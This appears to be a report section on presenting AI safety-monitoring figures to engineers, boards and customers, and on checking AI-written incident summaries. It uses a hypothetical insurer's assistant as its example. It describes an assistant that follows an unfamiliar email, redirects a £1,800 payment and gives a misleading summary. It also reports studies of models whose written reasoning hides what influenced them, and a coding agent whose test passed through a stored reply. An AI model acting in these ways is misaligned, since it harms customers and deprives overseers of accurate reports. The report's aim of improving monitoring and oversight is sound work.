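The hiring study also suggests that readers may misunderstand the number of unsafe sessions a detector misses. Participants scored lowest on the rule about qualified applicants who did *not* get an offer, about 11 percentage points lower than on the simplest rule. These applicants are false negatives, as are the unsafe sessions that a detector misses. The hiring example may have made this kind of error seem especially odd, since several participants asked why a company would reject qualified people at all. Ngai and colleagues warn that even everyday phrases such as "missed cases" and "false alarms" may confuse some readers.

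### Model cards and labels

It is hard to find a study that gave members of the public a real system card and tested whether they understood it. Research on similar documents mostly collects opinions, often from people who already work with AI.

*Interactive Model Cards* (2022) reports interviews with practitioners about model cards, which are short documents that describe a model's uses, performance and limits. All the practitioners doubted that an analyst without AI expertise would understand a card or know what to do with it. They may well be right, but they were predicting what non-experts would understand, and the interviews did not test it.

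In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 people labels modelled on the EU's energy ratings. The participants liked the labels' simplicity, though some misunderstood parts of them. Only one participant described himself as a beginner with AI, and everyone who applied to take part had at least some understanding of it.

Other researchers analyse the text itself. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) found that most of the statements did poorly on simple wording, with unexplained terms such as "human-in-the-loop". The statements were slightly harder to read than a sample of 50 other government documents. Text analysis can show that a report is probably too difficult, but a report in short, common words can still mislead.

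The best model for testing what non-experts understand from a safety report comes from research on explanations of individual AI decisions. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) used four questions about what an explanation stated and four about what it left unspecified. People read too much into the unspecified parts, which the first four questions alone would not have revealed. In a study of 316 people, *Explanation Navigator* (2026) likewise measured accuracy separately from how easy an explanation felt.

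Researchers have also tested the confusion matrix, a table that compares alarms with what actually happened. According to *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022), Shen and colleagues interviewed seven people and surveyed 102 to find out why standard versions confused them, then designed four alternatives. A flow chart and a bar chart worked best. For the insurer, a flow chart could start with 100,000 sessions, split them into 50 unsafe and 99,950 safe, and then split each group by whether there was an alarm.

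### Percentages, frequencies and words

Medical researchers have studied for decades how to explain small risks to non-statisticians. They usually advise replacing percentages with natural frequencies, counts out of a stated group, such as "3 out of 100 people like you". *Beyond Fracture Probability*, an article on explaining the risk of broken bones, reports that people consistently find these easier. It also recommends icon arrays, pictures of, say, 100 figures with the affected ones coloured in. These reduce denominator neglect, the tendency to notice how many people an event affects and ignore how many it could have affected.

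This advice works less well for rare events. In *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients*, 61% to 65% of cancer patients understood frequencies with small denominators, such as 1 in 5, but only 36% understood frequencies with large denominators. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* describes an experiment in which people read about a risk of death of 0.01%, 0.1%, 2% or 20% and were then asked to report it. The odds of giving the correct percentage were about three times as high for 2% as for 0.01%, and were similar for 0.01% and 0.1%.

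The insurer's overall rate of 0.05% lies between those two smallest risks. It equals 1 in 2,000, so an icon array would need 2,000 figures to show one unsafe session. Rates in the "1 in" format are also awkward to compare, because a larger number means a smaller risk, as with 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 310. The insurer would do better to use the same denominator throughout, reporting 32 unsafe sessions per 10,000 for claims and 2 per 10,000 for general enquiries.

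Odds may be clearer than frequencies for explaining two detectors in a row. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a randomised trial using medical tests, supports natural frequencies for a single test but found odds clearer when one test follows another. At the insurer, the odds that a session is unsafe start at about 1 to 2,000. An alarm from the first detector multiplies them by 90 (its 90% sensitivity divided by its 1% false-positive rate), which makes them about 1 to 22. If the second detector keeps the alarm, it multiplies the odds by 18, to about 1 to 1.2. An engineer can add a third detector with one more multiplication.

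Words alone are worse than either format. The cancer patients disagreed widely about what descriptions such as "good" and "very good" meant, and most often preferred words combined with numbers. AILuminate's grade of "Very Good" has the same weakness because it depends on a reference rate that readers can't tell from the words.

Most of these experiments concern a person's own health and an outcome that everybody recognises, such as death. An AI report gives a rate across many sessions for an outcome that the company itself defined. Frequencies probably help readers of AI reports too, since the arithmetic is the same, but researchers still need to test this.

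### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Companies may worry that giving a range will make readers trust a report less. The evidence suggests they are partly right, but that false confidence can reduce trust more. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) combined interviews with an experiment on chatbots that showed how confident they were in an answer. High confidence slightly increased people's trust before they learned whether the answer was right. Their trust fell further when a confident answer turned out to be wrong than when an answer marked as doubtful turned out to be right.

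By analogy, an insurer that reports "50 unsafe sessions" and later discovers 80 may lose more trust than one that gave a range at the start. But the experiment used single answers, which people could soon check. A reader may never learn the true number of unsafe sessions, so an overconfident insurer might never lose trust for its mistake.

People must also understand what the uncertainty refers to. In the chatbot study, some participants thought "confidence" meant the chance that the answer was correct, others thought it meant agreement among sources, and others thought the AI had already verified the answer. *EUCA* (2021) reports that almost all participants understood an AI system's error rate, but many struggled with a margin of error on a predicted number. A range in the same unit as the finding, such as "between 40 and 60 sessions", avoids some of this difficulty because readers don't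 have to calculate the range from "plus or minus 20%".

### From understanding to better decisions

In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 235 people to write an email for or against an AI system, such as a supermarket checkout that recognises faces. Each person wrote about two systems, using a one-page card for one and a full report for the other. Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

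| Group | Email rating with the report | Email rating with the card | Time saved with the card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 1 min 35 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 2 min 31 s |
| General public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 1 min 8 s |

Experts benefited from the short version at least as much as the public did, so a company shouldn't assume that its engineers prefer the long one. Specific and varied arguments were rated higher, and writers could recommend whatever they liked. The card helped people argue their case, but the ratings don't show whether they reached the right conclusion.

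Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, ran an experiment in which participants could do a task themselves, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Some participants had no information about the systems, some could look up each system's accuracy, and some could also look up the quality of its data.

The accuracy figure alone improved people's results considerably when poor systems were in the minority, but less when they were common. It helped people choose better systems but didn't make them use AI more often. When poor systems were common and people saw both figures, they avoided the poor ones. Yet they handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% compared with handing over every decision.

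An accurate report can therefore still leave people too cautious. If the insurer's customers read about dangerous advice and stopped using the assistant even to order a form, they would lose a convenience without becoming much safer. This is a good reason to tell readers what the finding means for their own choices.

### One day's result for three readers

Suppose the insurer's two detectors together flagged 81 of 100 known unsafe sessions in a test. On Tuesday, reviewers read the 90 alarms left after the second detector and correctly confirmed 40 as unsafe. Dividing 40 by 0.81 gives an estimate of about 50 unsafe sessions, with a 95% interval of roughly 41 to 58. An engineer could receive the result in this form.

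> On Tuesday, the monitor scored all 100,000 sessions. Stage one raised 1,045 alarms, 90 remained after stage two, and 40 sessions were confirmed unsafe (26 of 10,000 claims sessions and 14 of 90,000 general enquiries). In testing, the two stages together caught 81 of 100 known unsafe cases, a sensitivity of 81%. At that rate, the estimated total is about 50 unsafe sessions (95% interval 41 to 58), so the monitor missed about 10. The interval assumes that live failures resemble the test cases. Two of the confirmed cases involved danger to life. Traces are attached for all 40.

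The engineer needs the count at each stage to see where cases are disappearing. The engineer also needs to know the assumption behind the interval, because a new kind of fault could make the real total much higher, and the engineer can add test cases to address that.

The board has to decide whether the assistant should continue to handle claims.

> On Tuesday our assistant had 100,000 conversations. We estimate that in about 50 of them, or 5 in every 10,000, it did something that could have seriously harmed the customer. The true number is probably between 40 and 60, but could be higher if the assistant is failing in ways we have not tested. Staff found 40 cases and our checks missed about 10. Two of the 40 could have led to a death. The rate was about 2 in 10,000 for everything except claims, and 32 in 10,000 for claims. Should staff take over claims until we have reduced that rate?

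This version leaves out the 1,045 alarms, which a director could easily mistake for 1,045 dangerous conversations. "Something that could have seriously harmed the customer" replaces "unsafe", because only the insurer's staff know how the company defines that word. The two rates have the same denominator, so a director can compare them without arithmetic. The possible deaths appear separately because a director would not see them in the total.

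A customer with a burst pipe needs to know about claims and what to do next.

> Our assistant makes a serious mistake in about 3 of every 1,000 conversations about a claim. It could be 4, or more if there are mistakes we don't know to look for. Our checks find only about 8 in 10 of these mistakes, so the figure of 3 includes our estimate of the rest. If water may have reached anything electrical, stay out of the room and phone us, whatever the assistant tells you. If we pay you, check the amount against your letter.

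Giving the overall rate of 5 in 10,000 would be accurate, but it would make her risk look about six times smaller than it is. The denominator is 1,000 because people understand small denominators more easily, and rounding 3.2 to 3 changes little. "It could be 4" gives the upper end of the range, which matters more to her than the lower end. The instructions at the end let her protect herself even if she skips the numbers.

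All three versions include the denominator, the uncertainty and the missed cases, although the customer's version would be shorter and more comforting without the last two. The insurer can't know whether customers would understand their version, especially the sentence about missed mistakes, without testing it.

### Difficulties that remain

**Readers have no familiar risk to compare AI harm with.** In the COVID-19 experiment, people were more likely to report a risk correctly when a graphical scale compared it with the risk from flu. The insurer could compare the assistant with its human claims handlers, but it would have to check their conversations using the same definition and equally thorough methods.

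The time period also matters. Some people in the diabetes study didn't know whether the risk covered ten years or a lifetime. A rate per session is unclear in the same way, because people may use the assistant several times. If a customer has four sessions about her claim, each with an independent 32 in 10,000 risk of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 1.3%.

**Reports put rare, life-threatening cases beside common mistakes.** Three of the insurer's 50 daily cases endanger a life. That rate sounds negligible as three in 100,000 and scandalous as about 1,100 a year, though both figures are accurate. A board can learn almost nothing from a rise from two to four such cases in a day, so it seems more sensible to report the most serious cases by month or quarter, with a short description of what typically happened, than to include them in a daily rate.

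**Readers can mistake missing evidence for safety.** Only 12 of the 21 people who tried the Systemic Risk Index said they could tell a missing measurement from a bad result. A report based on the insurer's detectors would have shown no problem with appeals while the assistant was giving customers the wrong deadline. The insurer can list only the unmeasured types of harm it has thought of. Colour can make this worse. Ngai and colleagues suggest that people who see green may stop reading before they reach the details.

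**Simplifying a safety report can favour the company**, because the company usually decides what to leave out. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) found that almost all model cards describe a model's intended uses, while fewer discuss its limitations. The way figures are presented can also favour the company. If the insurer's rate of unsafe conversations fell from 10 to 5 per 10,000, the insurer could advertise "50% fewer unsafe conversations", and if the rate later returned to 10, it could say that 99.9% of conversations were still safe.

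Companies may also have little commercial reason to explain themselves more clearly. In the hiring study, people who understood a rule better tended to like it slightly less, though the correlation was only 0.11 and doesn't show that understanding caused the dislike.

### Possible remedies

A layered report puts a short summary first and links each claim to more detail. Bogucka and colleagues put a code on their card that opens the full report. Their experiment compared the card with the report and supports the short layer, but it didn't test whether people follow the link or benefit from having both. They also cite an earlier study by Bracamonte and colleagues, in which people found a short model card easier to understand but trusted the AI slightly less. One developer who used Bogucka's card worried that something might be missing because it was so simple. A visible link to the evidence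 might ease that worry, even for readers who never open it.

Links are useful only if readers can find the right part of the longer document. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) collected 947 different section names from the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards. Information about usage alone appeared under 97 of them. Standard headings would be an easy improvement and would make it more obvious when a company had left out a model's limitations.

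A fixed format would also limit a company's freedom to choose flattering numbers. Besides the denominator and the detector's error rates, a regulator or industry body could require every report to include the range, the estimated number of missed cases and the previous period's result in the same unit, even when the result was bad. Erlei and colleagues argue that light rules that regulators can enforce may work better than demands for complete detail. In their experiment, a single accuracy figure helped people considerably, which gives this argument some support. But those figures were always accurate, and the insurer's might not be, because it would be measuring itself.

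Testing reports for comprehension before publication would directly address all four aims. Ghosh and colleagues list readers misunderstanding the score display as a possible failure of the AILuminate benchmark, and their remedy is to test the display with its intended users and revise it. Shen's redesigned tables show that this process can produce better displays, although the evidence comes from one kind of chart.

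For the insurer, a first test could be small. If a quarter of customers misread a sentence in the same way, ten randomly chosen customers would include at least one of them 94% of the time. After reading the notice, each customer could answer four questions without looking back:

- Out of 1,000 conversations about claims, about how many include a serious mistake?
- Do the company's checks find all of these mistakes?
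- Is this assistant safer than those of other insurers?
- There is water near a socket and the assistant says you can go in. What do you do?

The correct answer to the third question is that the notice doesn't include this information. A customer who answers "yes" has inferred something that isn't in the notice, and asking her how clear she found it wouldn't reveal the mistake. The fourth matters most, and the insurer should keep rewriting the notice until nearly everybody answers this question correctly, even if some still can't remember the number.

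## Safety summaries written by AI

A language model can draft notices like the insurer's in seconds. Models already summarise traces, explain alarms and answer questions about logs. An analyst looking for groups of similar sessions can tolerate a few bad summaries, but a manager reading an AI-written account of one incident depends much more on its accuracy, because she will probably never open the trace.

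### From trace to draft

The simplest method is to give a model the whole trace and ask what happened. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, describe a research prototype that divides the work into smaller steps:

1. Software selects the useful records from the log and puts them in order, keeping what the agent wrote apart from what its tools returned.
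2. A model breaks the user's request into separate requirements.
3. For each step of the trace, a model proposes which requirements the agent treated as settled and which ones the records support. Each proposal has to cite a specific record.
4. Ordinary software discards any proposal that cites a missing record or the wrong kind of record.
5. The software then compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence. If the agent acted as though it had met a requirement but no record supports this, the requirement gets the label "ungrounded".
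6. A model turns the finished report into prose, under instructions to refer only to items in the report.

To test the prototype, a person worked through 32 traces of agents answering research questions and filled in the same kind of report by hand. The prototype's reports matched 82% of the person's entries on average. Reports that the same model filled in all at once matched 6%. A single wrong detail made an entry count as an error, so the 6% probably makes those reports look worse than a reader would find them.

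The person rated 73% of the prose summaries that the model wrote directly from the trace as reasonably complete, but rated 46% of them as unfaithful to what the agent had done. The person rated none of the prototype's 32 summaries as unfaithful. These results come from only 12 questions and a lightweight Google model, and a stronger model might need less help.

The prototype only produces a draft, so an insurer would still need somebody to check it. *DeepFaith* (2026) reports that in a study by Kramer and colleagues, fully automatic summaries of security incidents often omitted key details and introduced errors, while those with human involvement were more reliable.

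The checker needs a quick way to get from each sentence to its evidence. Docent's reports cite the agent runs behind each claim, and a reviewer can open the "reading plan" to trace how Docent reached a conclusion. Inspect Scout, a free tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, helps people analyse transcripts, and the institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* sets out the steps.

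### A convincing explanation can be wrong

The assistant gave the advice in the burst-pipe conversation because the proxy dropped the customer's message about the fuse box. A summary that blamed the assistant for underestimating the danger of water near electricity would be mistaken, even though it would sound plausible.

One way to test an explanation is to change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this by editing prompts and rerunning them. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could return in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had caused most of the errors.

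In another case, a model invented a file name for a tool call because of an instruction to respond with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing. An operator who read only that the model had "hallucinated a file" might not think to check the instructions it had given the model.

An investigation costs about $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues consider the measured changes reliable, but not the explanations their system writes afterwards. They describe these explanations as often compelling but probably incomplete or partly wrong. They also tried three tools that read a model's activations, but none made an AI agent better at predicting whether an edit would change the model's behaviour.

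The insurer could run the burst-pipe conversation 30 times with the missing message restored and 30 times without it, in a test copy where the assistant can't move money. If the dangerous advice mostly disappeared when the message was restored, that would be good evidence that its absence caused the advice. The evidence would be weaker if the provider had updated the model since the incident.

### Does written reasoning show the cause?

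Quoting the model's reasoning is quicker than running experiments, but the reasoning explains an answer only if the answer depended on it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes testing this by replacing a statement in the reasoning with its opposite, and treating the statement as irrelevant if the answer stays the same.

Researchers more often test this with hints. In 2025, Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models mentioned the hints that had influenced their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which extended the experiment to 12 models whose weights are public.

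Young first asked each model 498 questions without a hint, then asked them again with hints pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the written reasoning as acknowledging the hint's influence in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another.

| Hint | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
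| --- | --- |
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contains the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

Some answers may have changed by chance, which would make the reasoning look less faithful than it was. The result also depends on how faithfulness is judged. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got faithfulness rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly twice its 2025 result. But Young's hints were more explicit and the model may have changed, so the two scores don't show that models have become more open about their reasons.

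In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they know. A simpler explanation for some of the gap is that a model asked to choose one option doesn't need to list everything it considered. Either way, the insurer has the same practical problem, because a provider may pass on only the final answer.

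*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found mismatches without using planted hints, which are artificial. Models sometimes gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and justified each answer with different reasoning. At the insurer, an equivalent mistake would be answering "yes" to both "Is claim A larger than claim B?" and "Is claim B larger than claim A?" Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

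Some evidence also favours written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the task, although models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't exactly match the model's internal process. An operator should investigate immediately if an agent writes that it will hide a payment, but the absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence that the agent had no such aim.

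A safety report should present a model's reasoning as something the model wrote. The insurer can check the statement "Before paying £240, the model wrote that this was the approved amount." But "The assistant paid £240 because it misread the approved amount" asserts a cause, so the insurer should test it before publishing it, for example by changing how the claim record displays the amount and counting how often the error recurs.

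### Errors in AI summaries

A summary can be wrong even if it makes no claim about causes. AI summaries of software bug reports are probably the closest match to incident summaries. Nirujan examined 80 of them in *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) and found that about 48% left out information and about 12% included invented content.

AI-written summaries can contain invented details that look routine. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial tools that write up medical consultations, and two of the tools recorded physical examinations during telephone calls. Fox and colleagues also found important discrepancies in all 98 clinician-written notes they compared with transcripts, so human summaries aren't a perfect standard either. Their comparison was strict, since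 a good clinical note can leave out some of what a patient said.

Another common error is drawing a broader conclusion than the source supports. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Most of the ten models produced broader conclusions than the originals even when asked for accuracy, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the percentages may no longer apply.

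A summary could easily make the same error with the insurer's results by changing "the two stages caught 81 of 100 known unsafe cases in testing" to "the monitor catches 81% of unsafe conversations". The second version leaves out that the figure applies to live use only if live failures resemble the test cases.

A model may also change content that conflicts with its training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) asked models to stay faithful to such sources. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's responses, the reasoning described the source as misinformation and the output then departed from it. DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful in 81.3% of its responses. The researchers chose the sources to create a conflict, so ordinary summaries should have far fewer such errors. But safety traces contain more threats, scams and dangerous advice than ordinary documents do, and those passages are the most important to summarize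 accurately.

Agent traces are also long, which makes important details harder to find. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 100 real coding sessions in which a user later objected to one of the agent's decisions. They gave eight models each session up to the objection and asked them to identify the decision the user should have checked and cite evidence. Depending on the model, 34% to 55% of the responses cited at least one of the right records. For three of the models, the average fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest.

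When Sun and colleagues grouped related records and kept links to the originals, the range rose to between 37% and 61%. They also used this method in five research tasks with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one task, a connection test had passed by using a stored reply instead of contacting the live service. Codex disclosed this only when the review was added. The five cases were selected, so they can't show how often the review would help.

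### How a true summary can hide a payment

Suppose another of the insurer's customers asks how her claim for a damaged ceiling is going. The trace contains these steps.

| Span | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 1. `chat` | The customer asks about her claim |
| 2. `look_up_claim` | The record shows £1,800 approved, with payment on hold until staff confirm her bank details by phone |
| 3. `read_email` | An email from an unfamiliar address asks the insurer to use a new bank account |
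| 4. `update_details` | The assistant saves the new account |
| 5. `pay_claim` | The assistant pays £1,800 into it, although nobody has phoned the customer |
| 6. `chat` | The assistant tells the customer that the insurer has approved her claim |

An AI model then writes this summary:

> The customer asked about her claim for a damaged ceiling. The assistant found the claim and updated her details following an email. It told her that the insurer had approved the claim. No step reported an error.

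Every sentence in the summary is true, but a manager reading it would not learn that £1,800 may have gone to a fraudster. The summary follows the customer's question, which didn't mention the payment.

Vineis and colleagues' prototype could have a similar problem because it takes its requirements from the user's request. Its structured report would list the payment as a step but might not mark it as a problem. The insurer could add its own requirement that staff confirm new bank details before any payment. The prototype should then label that requirement "ungrounded", because the assistant acted as though staff had confirmed the details and no record shows that they had.

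### Checks on a summary

The first check links each sentence in the summary to a span. Software can reject a sentence with no link, and a reviewer can open the span to see whether it supports the sentence. This catches many invented facts, but the summary of the ceiling claim would pass even though it leaves out a payment. The insurer could catch that omission by also requiring a sentence in the summary for every span that moves money or changes a record. This would still miss harmful actions outside those two categories, such as sending a customer's medical details to the wrong person.

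Links also don't always lead back to the original evidence. Transluce warns that each step of a Docent investigation can cite only the items passed directly to it, so a final step that receives only summaries can't cite the traces behind them. This matters because a summary can be faithful to an intermediate report that is itself poor. When a model in a study by Vineis and colleagues wrote prose from such a report, the reviewer found the prose faithful to the report in 90% of cases but reasonably complete in only 48%.

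A form with required fields makes some omissions harder. Every summary could be required to include the severity, any money paid, the authorisation for it and anything missing from the records. Software should copy amounts and recipients directly from the trace instead of asking a model to write them. For the ceiling claim, the form would show "£1,800 paid" beside "authorisation: none found".

Severity ratings need a written standard. Fox and colleagues found that without one, two models barely agreed on the importance of medical details (a kappa of 0.18). With one, the kappa was 0.66, although that comparison used a different pair of models and different details. Even with a good standard, the fields cover only the harms their designers thought of. The field for unknowns also depends on the records. If the insurer's record of the burst-pipe conversation showed all three messages, nothing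 in it would prompt a model to fill in that field.

A second reader can check for omissions by listing the important events in the trace before seeing the summary. If this reader is an AI model, just asking it whether anything is missing probably won't work. Fox and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of medical notes, one correct and one with an error. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. The judges did much better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the best method flagged only 37% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of complete ones.

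People may be better than AI at noticing omissions, since Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught them about as often as other errors. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes software that points out possible omissions and unsupported claims to a human reviewer. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people also miss small, important errors in agents' traces. Neither people nor AI can find an event that was never recorded.

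*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,551 judgements by five models checking whether another model's work followed the rules. The models caught nearly all the errors when they could see the contrary evidence, however detailed the account of the work was. But more detail made some of them reject correct work more often. A second AI reader could therefore add to the reviewers' workload, and the experiment doesn't show how it would perform when the contrary evidence is missing.

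The insurer can test the whole process by planting facts that a sound summary must mention. Engineers could add an unauthorised payment to 50 test traces of different lengths and count how many summaries report it. Even if all 50 do, by the rule of three the summariser could still omit up to about 6% of similar payments. The result covers only the kinds of facts that the engineers thought to plant.
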